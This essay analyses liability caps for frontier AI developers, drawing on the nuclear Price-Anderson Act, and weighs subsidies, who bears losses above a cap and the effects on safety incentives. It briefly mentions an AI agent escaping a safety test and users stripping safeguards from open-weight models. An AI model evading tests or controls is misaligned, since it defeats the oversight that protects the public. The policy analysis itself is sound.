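### Entrants, small developers and open-weight publishers

Investors are enthusiastic about OpenAI and Anthropic, but they may not feel the same about a start-up with 20 employees. The infant-industry argument might better fit smaller companies and publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

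A cap helps a company only if the company could have paid more than the cap. Suppose a court finds a developer liable for $50 billion of damage, but the law caps liability at $10 billion. The cap applies only to developers of models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, which is one of the two thresholds in SB 3444.

| Developer | Money available, including insurance | Above the threshold? | Victims collect without the cap | Victims collect with the cap |
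|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established leader | $100 billion | yes | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| New entrant with one $150 million model | $1 billion | yes | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Small company with a $20 million biology model | $100 million | no | $100 million | $100 million |
| University that publishes a $20 million open-weight model | $5 billion | no | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Large technology company that publishes a $500 million open-weight model | $100 billion | yes | $50 billion | $10 billion |

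The cap saves the two richest companies $40 billion each and the others nothing. The new entrant qualifies for protection but goes bankrupt anyway. To prevent that, the cap would have to be below $1 billion, which would leave almost all the damage uncompensated.

The university has the best claim to receive help, because it gives its model away and so captures very little of the benefit, yet has other assets to lose. The threshold excludes the university and also creates a bad incentive, because a developer that planned to spend $95 million on training could gain protection by spending a little over $5 million more.

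Legislators who took the infant-industry argument seriously would limit a liability cap to companies below a certain size. They could use the threshold in Illinois's SB 315, which places duties on large frontier developers. SB 315 defines these partly by annual revenue above $500 million, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Anthropic, which took in about $16 billion in six months, would be far too big to qualify for the cap.

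But a small developer can cause a very large accident. A cheap model trained on biological data might help someone make a pathogen, and its developer would have little money to compensate victims, with or without a cap. Open-weight publishers may produce the largest spillovers in the industry, but they can't withdraw a model once people have copied it, and users can strip out its safeguards. Paying for independent tests before release would help a university publish safely, while a cap would only make publishing cheaper.

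### Contracts and incumbents

Many small companies build products on frontier models trained by others, and a liability cap for developers could leave these companies worse off. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of one of its model bills, accuses developers of using contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that can't test or fix the underlying model. The summary gives no examples, but OpenAI's limit on what business customers can recover supports part of the accusation. But developers also take on some of their customers' risk, mainly in copyright claims.

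Suppose a software company with $20 million of assets sells hospitals a scheduling agent that runs on a large developer's model. The model fails and patients suffer $50 million of harm. Under terms like OpenAI's, the software company could recover only a year's fees from the developer. If it has also promised to indemnify the developer, it may owe whatever the patients collect from the developer. Either the limit on recovery or the indemnity could bankrupt it. A $10 billion statutory cap would make no difference because the harm is far below that amount.

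In a larger accident, the cap could make hospitals and software companies worse off. If the damage came to $15 billion, victims who had collected $10 billion from the developer would have a strong reason to sue them for the rest. In some states, a defendant that was only partly at fault can owe the whole remaining amount.

Price-Anderson avoids this by protecting everyone who might be liable. Reitze and Rowe (1987), in *The Price-Anderson Act — Limited Liability for the Nuclear Industry*, note that the Act's limit covers builders, parts suppliers, and even an airline whose plane crashes into a reactor. An AI cap could do the same, but victims would then have nobody to sue for losses above it. The Future of Life Institute's bill would instead make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, exempt start-ups and businesses that deploy the models, and void any contract that required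 others to indemnify the developer. Open-weight developers would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, even if someone else had modified the model.

On balance, a cap would probably favour incumbents. It would lower the cost of capital for companies with substantial assets to lose and do little for those with few. Any conditions attached to the cap would widen the difference. If qualifying cost $10 million a year in tests and paperwork, it would take a fifth of the revenue of a company with $50 million in annual sales, but a negligible share of Anthropic's.

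A liability cap would make a start-up more valuable if it became large, which should attract some extra investment to new companies. But investors usually worry more about a start-up running out of cash or losing to a rival than about liability, and the cap would also make its biggest rivals richer.

### How ten years became 108

Congress originally gave the Price-Anderson Act a ten-year term. It first extended the Act in 1966, shortly before it expired, and again in 1975, to 1987. A later extension ran through 2025. In 2024 Congress added 40 years, to 31 December 2065, which the Congressional Research Service counts as the fifth extension. In *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had welcomed a proposed 20-year extension.

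The United States now has 94 licensed reactors, more than any other country, and they generate about a fifth of its electricity. Yet the industry still considers the liability limits a prerequisite for building new ones, so it has not met Mill's standard that a protected industry should eventually be able to do without protection.

Companies that benefited from the Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear liability supplied much of the evidence that they needed it. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the Act in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. Chief Justice Burger's opinion accepted a lower court's finding that two nuclear power plants would probably not be completed without the Act. That finding rested largely on the industry's testimony to Congress.

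Lobbying isn't the whole explanation. By the 1980s, some environmental groups also saw a use for the Act, provided that Congress revised it substantially. Reitze and Rowe point out that without the Act, a bankrupt utility might have left victims with only $160 million of insurance. In 2005 Congress asked the nuclear regulator to review whether the Act was still needed, considering the industry's condition, the availability of insurance and the state of safety knowledge. These were sensible criteria, but Congress didn't specify what result would end the protection. The resulting study, by Arceneaux and colleagues, recommended only modest changes. According to the accompanying letter, the Act was valuable because it provided a prompt and fair way to settle claims. That may be true, but it would apply equally to an old industry.

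Mill wrote that protection should be "strictly limited in point of time" and should also shrink during its later years. Price-Anderson's protection grew instead, because its liability cap lagged far behind inflation for the first three decades.

### What an expiry rule could measure

A fixed end date is the easiest rule to check, but it ignores whether anything has changed. Insurers might be ready to offer coverage after three years or still unwilling after ten, and developers might rush to release risky models before the deadline. Congress can also extend the date, as it did for nuclear power.

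The law could instead end the cap once insurers offered enough coverage, say $10 billion per developer at an affordable price. This condition most closely matches the reason for the cap. However, few developers would buy insurance for losses they don't have to pay, so the cap itself would slow the growth of coverage above it. Judging by nuclear power, the wait could be long. Reactor sites must carry the most private insurance available, but today's $500 million is worth less after inflation than the $60 million of 1957.

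A test based on company assets would end a developer's protection once it could pay for its own accidents. Under a market-value limit of $500 billion, Anthropic and OpenAI would not have qualified for protection in 2026. But market value can vanish after an accident, just when victims need the money. A test based on cash would be more reliable, although a company could keep its cash low by spending it or by moving its AI business into a subsidiary.

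Five or ten years of loss data might well give insurers enough experience to price ordinary claims, but they would learn very little from it about catastrophes. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 a year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. Even at 1 in 20 a year, that chance is about 60%. Loss records from 2027 also might not apply to the much more capable models of 2037.

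Under any of these rules, lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat models released before the cap expires. Under Price-Anderson, a reactor keeps its coverage for as long as it operates, even if Congress lets the authority to cover new ones lapse. Reactors eventually close, but copies of an open-weight model could circulate indefinitely. To end for every model at once, an AI cap would have to exclude all accidents after a set date, regardless of when the developer released the model.

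The most credible arrangement is probably a fixed expiry date combined with a cap that rises every year. A cap that began at $20 billion and rose by $20 billion a year would reach $200 billion in its tenth year, so developers would take back more of the risk each year, as Mill wanted. A later Congress could still stop the increases or extend the date, but only by passing a law. Under a test based on insurance or assets, by contrast, the protection would continue until an official declared that the industry had matured.

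## Who would pay for losses above a cap?

A liability cap moves losses onto other people only if the company could have paid more than the cap. For a company with no insurance, let *H* be the harm from an accident, *W* the company's assets and *C* the cap. The implicit subsidy is the expected difference between what the company would pay without the cap and with it:

Subsidy = E[min(*H*, *W*)] − E[min(*H*, *W*, *C*)]

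Here min means the smallest of the amounts in brackets, and E is the expected value, the sum of each possible payment multiplied by its probability. Victims bear this amount unless a government compensates them.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer's models have a 1% chance each year of doing $1 billion of harm, a 0.1% chance of doing $50 billion and a 0.01% chance of doing $1 trillion. The expected harm from these accidents is $10 million, $50 million and $100 million a year, or $160 million in total.

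| Assets | Rule | Payment for $1 billion of harm | Payment for $50 billion | Payment for $1 trillion | Expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | no cap | $1 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion | $70 million |
| $100 billion | $20 billion cap | $1 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $32 million |
| $100 billion | $200 billion cap | $1 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion | $70 million |
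| $100 billion | $200 billion cap, with compulsory cover to that amount | $1 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion | $80 million |
| $1.5 trillion | no cap | $1 billion | $50 billion | $1 trillion | $160 million |
| $1.5 trillion | $20 billion cap | $1 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $32 million |

With $100 billion of assets, the developer can pay for the two smaller accidents in full, but the largest one bankrupts it. Victims therefore bear $90 million a year of expected harm even without a cap. The $20 billion cap adds $38 million. About $30 million of that comes from the $50 billion accident, which the developer could have paid for in full. Only $8 million comes from the trillion-dollar accident, because its victims would have collected a tenth of their losses even without the cap.

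*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) argues for a cap set well above companies' assets, together with compulsory insurance. Bankruptcy already limits what companies pay, so this combination would leave victims better off than they are now. If a developer runs out of money at $100 billion, a $200 billion cap changes nothing by itself, but if the law also required insurance up to $200 billion, victims of the largest accident would collect twice as much.

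A developer with $1.5 trillion could pay for all three accidents. The $20 billion cap then shifts $128 million a year, more than three times as much as for the poorer developer.

The cap would cost victims nothing in about 999 years out of 1,000, and $30 billion or $80 billion in the other. Anyone who agreed to take over that risk would want far more than the $38 million a year that may sound trivial for a company with $100 billion. To be sure of paying, they would need $80 billion available. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, it would cost $4 billion a year.

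### What the company is worth after the accident

The example treats the developer's assets as fixed, but a catastrophe would shrink them. Customers might leave, regulators might order the model off the market, and investors might refuse to put in more money. A share price mostly reflects expected future profits, which the company can't pay to victims today. Before its share offering, Anthropic held cash equal to less than a tenth of the company's valuation in that offering.

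Horst (2006) raises the same problem for reactors in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*. A company that loses its only plant in an accident has little left to pay with unless it holds other assets or insurance.

If the trillion-dollar accident cuts the richer developer's value from $1.5 trillion to $300 billion, the developer's expected payment without a cap falls from $160 million to $90 million a year. The $20 billion cap then shifts $58 million a year onto victims instead of $128 million, but only because the accident has destroyed most of the money they could have claimed.

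The owners may also gain less from a cap than the public loses. Horst points out that a company facing ruinous liability can close, so a cap is never worth more to its owners than the profit they make by staying open. Suppose a developer earns $50 million a year under a cap that shifts $128 million a year in expected harm to the public. Under full liability, it would lose $78 million a year and close. The cap is worth $50 million a year to the owners and costs the public $128 million. Society gains from keeping this developer open only if its work brings other people more than $78 million a year in benefits.

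### Estimates for nuclear power

Economists' estimates of the implicit subsidy from the Price-Anderson Act vary widely because there is little data on accidents severe enough to exceed its liability cap.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year under the original $560 million cap, and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988. To estimate how often accidents of different sizes would happen, they fitted a curve through two points. The first came from insurance premiums. Reactor operators paid about $400,000 a year for the first $160 million of insurance, and roughly $280,000 of that covered expected claims. The second was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate that a reactor had an 8 in 10 million chance each year of a worst-case accident, which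 would do $10 billion of property damage.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts. Insurers paid the first $160 million of any accident, however large, but Dubin and Rothwell assumed that they paid only for accidents costing less than $160 million in total. Part of the premium therefore reflected the chance of a big accident, and the original estimates were between four and ten times too high. Heyes and Liston-Heyes report the corrected figures, $13.3 million and $2.3 million, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000).

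Horst then found that both calculations had mistakenly left a term out of the formula for the curve. Restoring it reduced the subsidy to $33,000 a year before 1988 and $3,000 after. But Horst also doubted the $10 billion worst case, because it left out deaths and injuries. With an admittedly arbitrary worst case of $500 billion and a more realistic model of the insurance contracts, the subsidy rose to between $1 million and $5 million.

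The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) used engineering studies of accidents, rather than insurance premiums, to estimate the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, or less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

| Estimate | Worst accident assumed | Yearly chance per reactor | Subsidy under the $560 million cap | Subsidy under later, higher caps |
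|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $10 billion | 8 in 10 million | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $10 billion | 8 in 10 million | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Horst, same model with the formula corrected | $10 billion | 8 in 10 million | $33,000 | $3,000 |
| Horst, larger worst case | $500 billion | 8 in 10 million | $1.2–5.1 million | $1.0–3.4 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | $500 billion | 3 in 100 million | no estimate | $600,000 |

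The first three rows share the same cap, premium and worst accident, yet the highest estimate is about 1,800 times the lowest. The figures use prices from different years, but inflation explains very little of this gap. The worst accident contributes only about $8,000 a year because it is so unlikely. Nearly all of the $60 million comes from the part of the curve for which the economists had no data.

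A rough calculation suggests that Dubin and Rothwell's $60 million, the highest estimate, is too high. If $280,000 a year was the expected cost of the first $160 million of damage, a reactor would have an accident exceeding $160 million at most about once every 570 years on average. If no accident could cost more than $10 billion, losses above the $560 million cap would then average at most $16.5 million a year. Heyes and Liston-Heyes's $13.3 million is below that ceiling, but is plausible only if most large accidents come close to the worst case.

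Horst's smallest figures have a different problem. The corrected model implies that each reactor has a 6.8% chance per year of an accident that does at least $1 million of damage outside the plant. With 100 reactors, the United States would have had about seven such accidents a year, which hasn't happened.

The Congressional Budget Office's numbers are also inconsistent. A $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years costs an average of $15,000 a year, not $600,000. An average of $600,000 would require about 1.2 accidents in a million years. The office cites a limit of once in a million years for some of the accidents on which it based its estimate, so the printed frequency may be a mistake. It also warned readers not to treat the result as a precise estimate.

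The Fukushima accident in 2011 suggests that even $600,000 could be too low. It caused more than $200 billion in damage, and by then the world's reactors had operated for roughly 14,000 years combined. If such accidents happened once every 14,000 reactor-years, losses above a $10 billion cap would average about $14 million per reactor each year. A single accident is weak evidence, and American reactors may be safer or less exposed to tsunamis. But the subsidy is as small as the office calculated only if the engineering estimates are right about extremely rare events.

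Anthony Heyes later warned in *Regulation* (2002) that policymakers should take such figures, including his own, "heavily salted", because the method assumes that insurers know the true odds of a disaster and charge accordingly. He thought insurers knew those odds no better than anyone else, and that the subsidy could be from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a large reactor producing 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, that is between $40 million and $2.4 billion annually. Even the low end is about three times the larger of the two estimates Heyes had helped to publish.

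Heyes had no doubt that the subsidy existed. Some defenders of the Act had argued that it provided no real subsidy because no accident had ever exceeded the cap. Heyes replied that if the government offered to pay for someone's car insurance, that person would be better off whether or not they crashed.

### Full payment or bankruptcy as the comparison

These estimates also measure something different from the subsidy in the worked example, because they compare what reactor owners pay under the cap with what they would pay if they could cover every loss. Horst objects that the realistic alternative to a cap is bankruptcy. For the developer with $100 billion, the subsidy is $128 million a year when compared with full payment but $38 million when compared with bankruptcy. Victims would bear the other $90 million with or without the cap.

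Geoffrey Rothwell, one of the economists behind the first estimate, later defended the Act with a similar argument. According to Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, he concluded in 2002 that the Act had given the industry no direct subsidy and that it protected the public better than ordinary liability would. Under ordinary liability, a utility that could not pay would go bankrupt, whereas the Act makes every reactor owner contribute.

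Rothwell is right if the common fund exceeds what the utility could have paid alone. If a utility has $5 billion and the fund holds $16 billion, victims of a $30 billion accident collect $11 billion more under the Act. If the utility belongs to a corporation with $40 billion that courts could reach, the victims collect $14 billion less. The gain in the first case comes from the industry's contributions, which Congress could require without a cap, though owners would resist an open-ended obligation.

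### Why an estimate for AI would be less certain

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the implicit subsidy from a liability cap for AI developers. Economists estimated the subsidy for reactors from insurance prices, but that method would work badly for AI because insurers have sold developers so little coverage. The price of a $50 million policy is almost no help in estimating the chance of a $50 billion accident.

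Engineering estimates would also be harder for AI. A nuclear engineer can work out how a pump might fail, what would happen if the backup also failed, and how far the wind would carry the radiation. An AI developer would have to predict what millions of users might attempt, including criminals who change their methods when one fails.

Records of everyday incidents may not help much in estimating losses above a cap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that AI incidents seem to be getting rarer relative to use, while the largest possible loss from a single incident seems to be growing. It warns that rare, severe events could come to account for most of the expected loss if developers do little to control them.

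In the worked example, the size of the subsidy depends heavily on the chance of the trillion-dollar accident. If that chance is 1 in 100 a year instead of 1 in 10,000, the subsidy from a $20 billion cap rises from $128 million to $9.8 billion for the developer with $1.5 trillion, and from $38 million to $830 million for the developer with $100 billion. If it is 1 in 100,000, the subsidies are $40 million and $31 million. Informed people could disagree over that whole range, and no record of past accidents would settle the disagreement.

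The size of the subsidy is also uncertain because the formula assumes that the company is liable, while victims might have to prove negligence and might fail. If they would win only half the time, the subsidy is half as large, because a cap takes nothing from people who would have lost in court anyway. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks developers would probably escape liability for some harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because victims could not show whose agent caused what. The subsidy is smaller under weak liability rules and would grow if legislators strengthened them.

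A legislature could still ask for a range of estimates before voting on a cap. Each estimate would need stated assumptions about the chance and size of accidents, how much the developer could pay afterwards, and how often victims would win.

### Victims, taxpayers, insurers and rivals

Suppose an AI model does $200 billion of harm, and its developer has $1 billion of insurance and $99 billion of other assets. Four other developers are the same size. The bill could fall on quite different people, depending on the law:

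| Arrangement | Insurer | Developer | Rival developers | Taxpayers | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $1 billion | $99 billion | nothing | nothing | $100 billion |
| $20 billion cap | $1 billion | $19 billion | nothing | nothing | $180 billion |
| $20 billion cap with a government backstop for the rest | $1 billion | $19 billion | nothing | $180 billion | nothing |
| $20 billion cap with an industry fund | $1 billion | $3.8 billion | $15.2 billion | nothing | $180 billion |
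| No cap, with rivals liable for the shortfall | $1 billion | $99 billion | $100 billion | nothing | nothing |

Victims bear any losses that nobody else pays for. With a $20 billion cap and $200 billion of valid claims, they would collect ten cents on the dollar. The law would also need a rule for dividing the money among them, or the first people to win in court might take all of it.

Some victims have their own insurance. If a computer worm shuts a factory, the factory's insurer may pay for the lost production and then sue the developer to recover the money. A cap limits what that insurer can recover, and its other customers may eventually pay through higher premiums. But Trout expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. A factory that closed because an AI-assisted attack brought down the power grid might collect nothing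 from its own insurer.

Taxpayers pay some costs after any disaster, such as emergency services and medical care for people without insurance. They pay much more if the government has promised a backstop or decides to help afterwards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability and set up a public fund that paid victims and their families about $7 billion. They were compensated better than victims of most disasters, but their compensation depended on a decision Congress made after the attacks.

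The public can end up paying even without a cap. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, yet the government had to keep the owner of the Fukushima plant in business so that it could compensate people. US law caps liability for nuclear accidents. Earth Track, a group critical of energy subsidies, expects that even a moderately sized reactor accident there would exhaust the available insurance and leave taxpayers with most of the cost.

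CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop, modelled on Price-Anderson, for AI losses too large for private insurers. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) suggests private insurance for ordinary harm from AI agents and a public or pooled fund for shocks that affect everyone at once. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether public money should cover private risks from AI, which, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good.

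Developers could pay for a government backstop themselves. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government charge a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. If the fee matched the expected cost to taxpayers, the backstop would not subsidize developers on average. But setting the fee correctly would require estimates of rare accidents that nobody can currently make with confidence, so taxpayers might still pay far more than the fees had raised.

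Private insurers could handle only the smaller disasters. Trout (2025) estimates that a single company can buy at most $20 billion of property and liability coverage. All American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to owe. A $1 trillion AI accident would use up nearly all of this surplus, which insurers also need for other disasters, such as hurricanes.

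Rival developers would normally owe nothing for an accident they did not cause. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that they jointly pay whatever the responsible developer cannot. Each rival's share would depend on its riskiness, as judged by measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. Friedman also hopes this would lead developers to watch one another more closely.

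This arrangement would raise the limit on compensation but not remove it. Five developers with $100 billion each could pay at most half of a $1 trillion loss. In practice they would probably have less, because a disaster at one AI company would lower the value of all of them. If it halved every developer's assets, they could pay only a quarter of the loss.

### Would the public pay for extreme losses anyway?

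A supporter of caps can reply that no company could pay for a true catastrophe, so the public would bear most of the loss with or without a cap. This is essentially correct for losses as large as those from the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States $16 trillion according to an estimate Friedman cites. If an engineered virus did the same damage, a developer with $100 billion could pay for about 0.6% of it without a cap, and a $20 billion cap would reduce that to about 0.1%.

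A cap would reduce compensation even for disasters the developer could pay for in full. If a developer could pay up to $100 billion but its liability were capped at $20 billion, victims of a $50 billion accident would lose $30 billion in compensation, and victims of a $100 billion accident would lose $80 billion. The loss would stay at $80 billion for larger accidents, because the developer could not have paid more than $100 billion anyway. In any accident of $100 billion or more, the cap would therefore remove 80% of what victims would have collected. Its effect on the share of damage compensated would be largest at exactly $100 billion, where that share would fall from 100% to 20%.

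The argument that developers couldn't pay for losses above a cap anyway fails for a wider range of losses when developers are wealthier. A company that still had $1 trillion after an accident could fully compensate victims for losses up to that amount. Trout finds little evidence that the major developers would be unable to pay a $20 billion judgment, so a cap near that level would protect money that victims could otherwise collect.

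The reply also assumes that courts can act only after a catastrophe. *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, an article in Noema, proposes charging developers for uninsurable risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Suppose an AI agent does $100 million of damage, and investigators conclude that there was a 5% chance of it doing $1 trillion. A court could order the developer to pay an extra $50 billion for the risk it took, while the developer still had the money. Courts would need a credible way to estimate that 5%, and they might not be able to award such a sum under current law. Even if they could, a $20 billion cap on everything the developer owed for the event would cut the award by more than half.

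If the public would bear the same losses without a cap, the cap could be set at or above the most the developer could pay. A cap that high would not reduce victims' compensation, but it also would not save the developer any money.

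## Would a cap make developers less careful?

A company that cares only about profit adds safety measures until the next dollar spent would save less than a dollar in expected damages. If a cap limits damages to a certain amount, preventing harm beyond that amount saves the company nothing. The cap therefore weakens the incentive to prevent very large accidents, if the company could have paid more than the cap.

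Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a developer's model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The developer can reduce that chance by buying one of three safety plans. The table shows each plan's price plus the damages the developer should expect to pay under strict liability, assuming it has enough money to pay them.

| Safety plan | Price | Remaining risk | Total cost without a cap | With a $20 billion cap | With a $5 billion cap |
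|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 2% | $4 billion | $400 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $210 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $150 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $220 million | $205 million |

Without a cap, the comprehensive plan is cheapest for the developer, but the advanced plan is cheapest with a $20 billion cap and the basic plan with a $5 billion cap. Moving from the advanced plan to the comprehensive one costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. With a $20 billion cap, that move would save the developer only $80 million in damages.

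This increases the implicit subsidy. With a $20 billion cap, the public would bear $180 million in expected uncompensated losses if the developer kept the comprehensive plan. Because the developer switches to the advanced plan, the public bears $900 million.

### Shavell's analysis

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses companies that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. If a company spends *x* on precautions, the chance of an accident is *p*(*x*) and the harm from an accident is *L*, then the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A company that can lose only a smaller amount, *C*, under strict liability minimises roughly *x* + *p*(*x*)*C* instead, so it spends too little on precautions. If *L* is $200 billion and *C* is $20 billion, a further $1 million of precautions has to reduce the chance of an accident ten times as much to be worthwhile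 for the company as it does to be worthwhile for society.

Shavell had bankruptcy in mind, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, point out that a statutory cap can make a solvent company behave the same way. A cap can even be worse for safety than the prospect of bankruptcy. When a company near bankruptcy spends on safety, it has less left to pay victims, so in effect the victims bear part of the cost. This can lead it to spend more than it otherwise would, sometimes too much. A cap stays the same whatever the company spends, so it has no such effect.

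Limited losses also encourage too much risky activity. In Shavell's example, a utility with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Even a utility that would run the plant carefully might not build it if it had to pay for all the damage an accident caused.

Negligence law preserves care better than strict liability because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer's lawyers can then tell its managers that following the best safety practices might save the company from bankruptcy. If courts treated the comprehensive plan as reasonable care, the developer in the table would buy it under any cap above $30 billion, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability.

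But a low cap can also stop negligence law from making developers careful. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with only $5 billion of assets would pay $200 million for the comprehensive plan, but only $60 million for the basic plan and expected damages together, even if a court would certainly find it negligent. Negligence law would therefore not give the developer enough incentive to choose the comprehensive plan, although Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive would be significant. A $5 billion cap would have the same effect on a much richer developer.

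The advantage of negligence law also depends on how courts treat causation. A careless developer may escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care. In the example, a fifth of the accidents under the advanced plan would also have happened under the comprehensive one. If courts always excused the developer for those, negligence law would need the same $37.5 billion cap as strict liability to produce the same care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this result holds whenever precautions affect only the chance of an accident and the limit on liability is fixed. Ramakrishnan notes that, in practice, courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when a defendant was clearly careless.

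Negligence law does less to limit activity, because a careful developer does not pay for the accidents that still happen. Weil argues that negligence law could leave developers not liable for failures that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, since a court could not name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be careless. A Pennsylvania court, for example, held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. If courts took that view of AI models, a cap would also weaken the incentive not to release a dangerous one.

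### Does care stop responding above a high cap?

Trout argues that a sufficiently high cap would do little damage to safety because spending to prevent rare, enormous losses probably responds little to extra liability. In the paper's example, raising a cap far above $200 billion would make developers less active but not more careful. Trout offers no data for this.

The claim holds in Ramakrishnan's example, where the developer buys the comprehensive plan under either a $40 billion or a $400 billion cap because no better plan is available. Real developers usually have further options, such as testing a model for longer or waiting for better methods of understanding how it works. Trout might count a six-month delay as less activity rather than a precaution, but it protects the public in the same way.

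Whether Trout is right also depends on whether the measures that prevent moderate accidents prevent extreme ones. Suppose a developer has a 0.2% chance of causing a $50 billion accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion one. Better monitoring of its AI agents would cost $30 million and halve both risks. The developer would buy it under a $200 billion cap, since halving the risk of the smaller accident alone would reduce its expected liability by $50 million.

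Suppose that removing dangerous biological data from the model's training would also cost $30 million, but would halve only the risk of the trillion-dollar accident. This would prevent $50 million of expected harm. With a $200 billion cap, the developer would save only $10 million in expected damages, so it would leave the data in.

Measures that make accidents smaller are an even harder case for Trout. If an emergency shutdown system would reduce the damage from an accident from $500 billion to $250 billion, a developer with a $200 billion cap would owe the same amount either way and have no financial reason to install it. If the system would reduce the damage to $50 billion, the developer would save $150 billion in an accident and might well install it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find this all-or-nothing pattern whenever precautions reduce only the size of the harm.

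A cap would not make a developer less careful if the developer could not pay more than the cap anyway. Anthropic's cash before its share offering and the money it raised in the offering total about $212 billion, but it has promised to spend far more than that on computing power. A $200 billion cap would therefore probably have little effect on how careful it is. Alphabet might be able to pay more than $200 billion from its other businesses, so the cap could weaken its incentive to be careful.

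Trout's argument is plausible for a cap near $200 billion, at least for developers that could not pay much more. It does not support a $20 billion cap, because several developers could easily pay more than that.

### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Gabriel Weil proposed in Noema that developers be charged for uninsurable risks that smaller accidents reveal. The charge would take the form of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he explains that ordinary damages cannot deter some disasters, because nobody could sue after human extinction or the collapse of the courts.

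Suppose a model causes a modest accident, and the evidence shows that releasing it carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone. The expected toll is 100 deaths from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second. At $10 million per life, a figure American regulators use, the expected deaths amount to about $81 billion in harm. If a developer taking such risks could expect ten modest accidents that lead to lawsuits, punitive damages in each case should be about $8.1 billion.

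Weil would impose most punitive damages in cases where preventing the small accident would also have reduced the chance of a catastrophe. An agent that escaped from a safety test would be a better candidate than a chatbot that gave bad tax advice. Because the award would depend on the risk the developer took, a developer could reduce the award by removing dangerous biological data, even if the data had nothing to do with the smaller accident. This would restore the incentive that Trout's cap removes.

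Juries would have to estimate these risks with help from experts who disagreed. Weil thinks they could make large errors without ruining the incentive to be careful, as long as they did not consistently guess too high or too low. That seems right for a developer deciding whether to run a test, since it cares about the average award, but it is less reassuring if one mistaken award could bankrupt the developer.

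A more serious difficulty is that a catastrophe might happen without a smaller accident first. If there were only a 50% chance of a smaller accident coming first, the award would have to be $162 billion to charge for the same risk, and few developers could pay that. Current law is another obstacle, because punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. Courts would almost certainly reject an $8.1 billion award in a case with $10 million of actual harm, because it would be 810 times the ordinary damages.

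A cap on ordinary damages alone would be easier to combine with Weil's scheme than one that also covered punitive damages. The scheme would use ordinary damages for risks up to the limit of what developers can insure, and punitive damages for larger risks. That limit is usually $10 billion today, according to the podcast, but Weil would raise it for a developer that could show it had bought more insurance. Congress could cap ordinary damages at the same limit, since developers would already be paying for larger risks through punitive damages. But victims of a catastrophe would collect nothing above the cap unless Congress set aside some of the earlier punitive awards for them.

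### The incentive not to investigate

Ramakrishnan warns that liability can also discourage developers from learning about their models' dangers. A company that tests its model thoroughly can cite the tests as proof of care. But the results may also help a plaintiff show that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which could lead to punitive damages. This problem is common among makers of dangerous products, but it is especially worrying for AI because the companies that build frontier models hold much of the expertise and information needed to study them.

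Liability can even encourage developers to release models in a riskier way. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of how people use it. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, victims of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Negligence law gives the developer some reason not to exploit this, since a court may find the open release careless. Strict liability would make damaging evidence more expensive for the developer without giving it the same reason for restraint.

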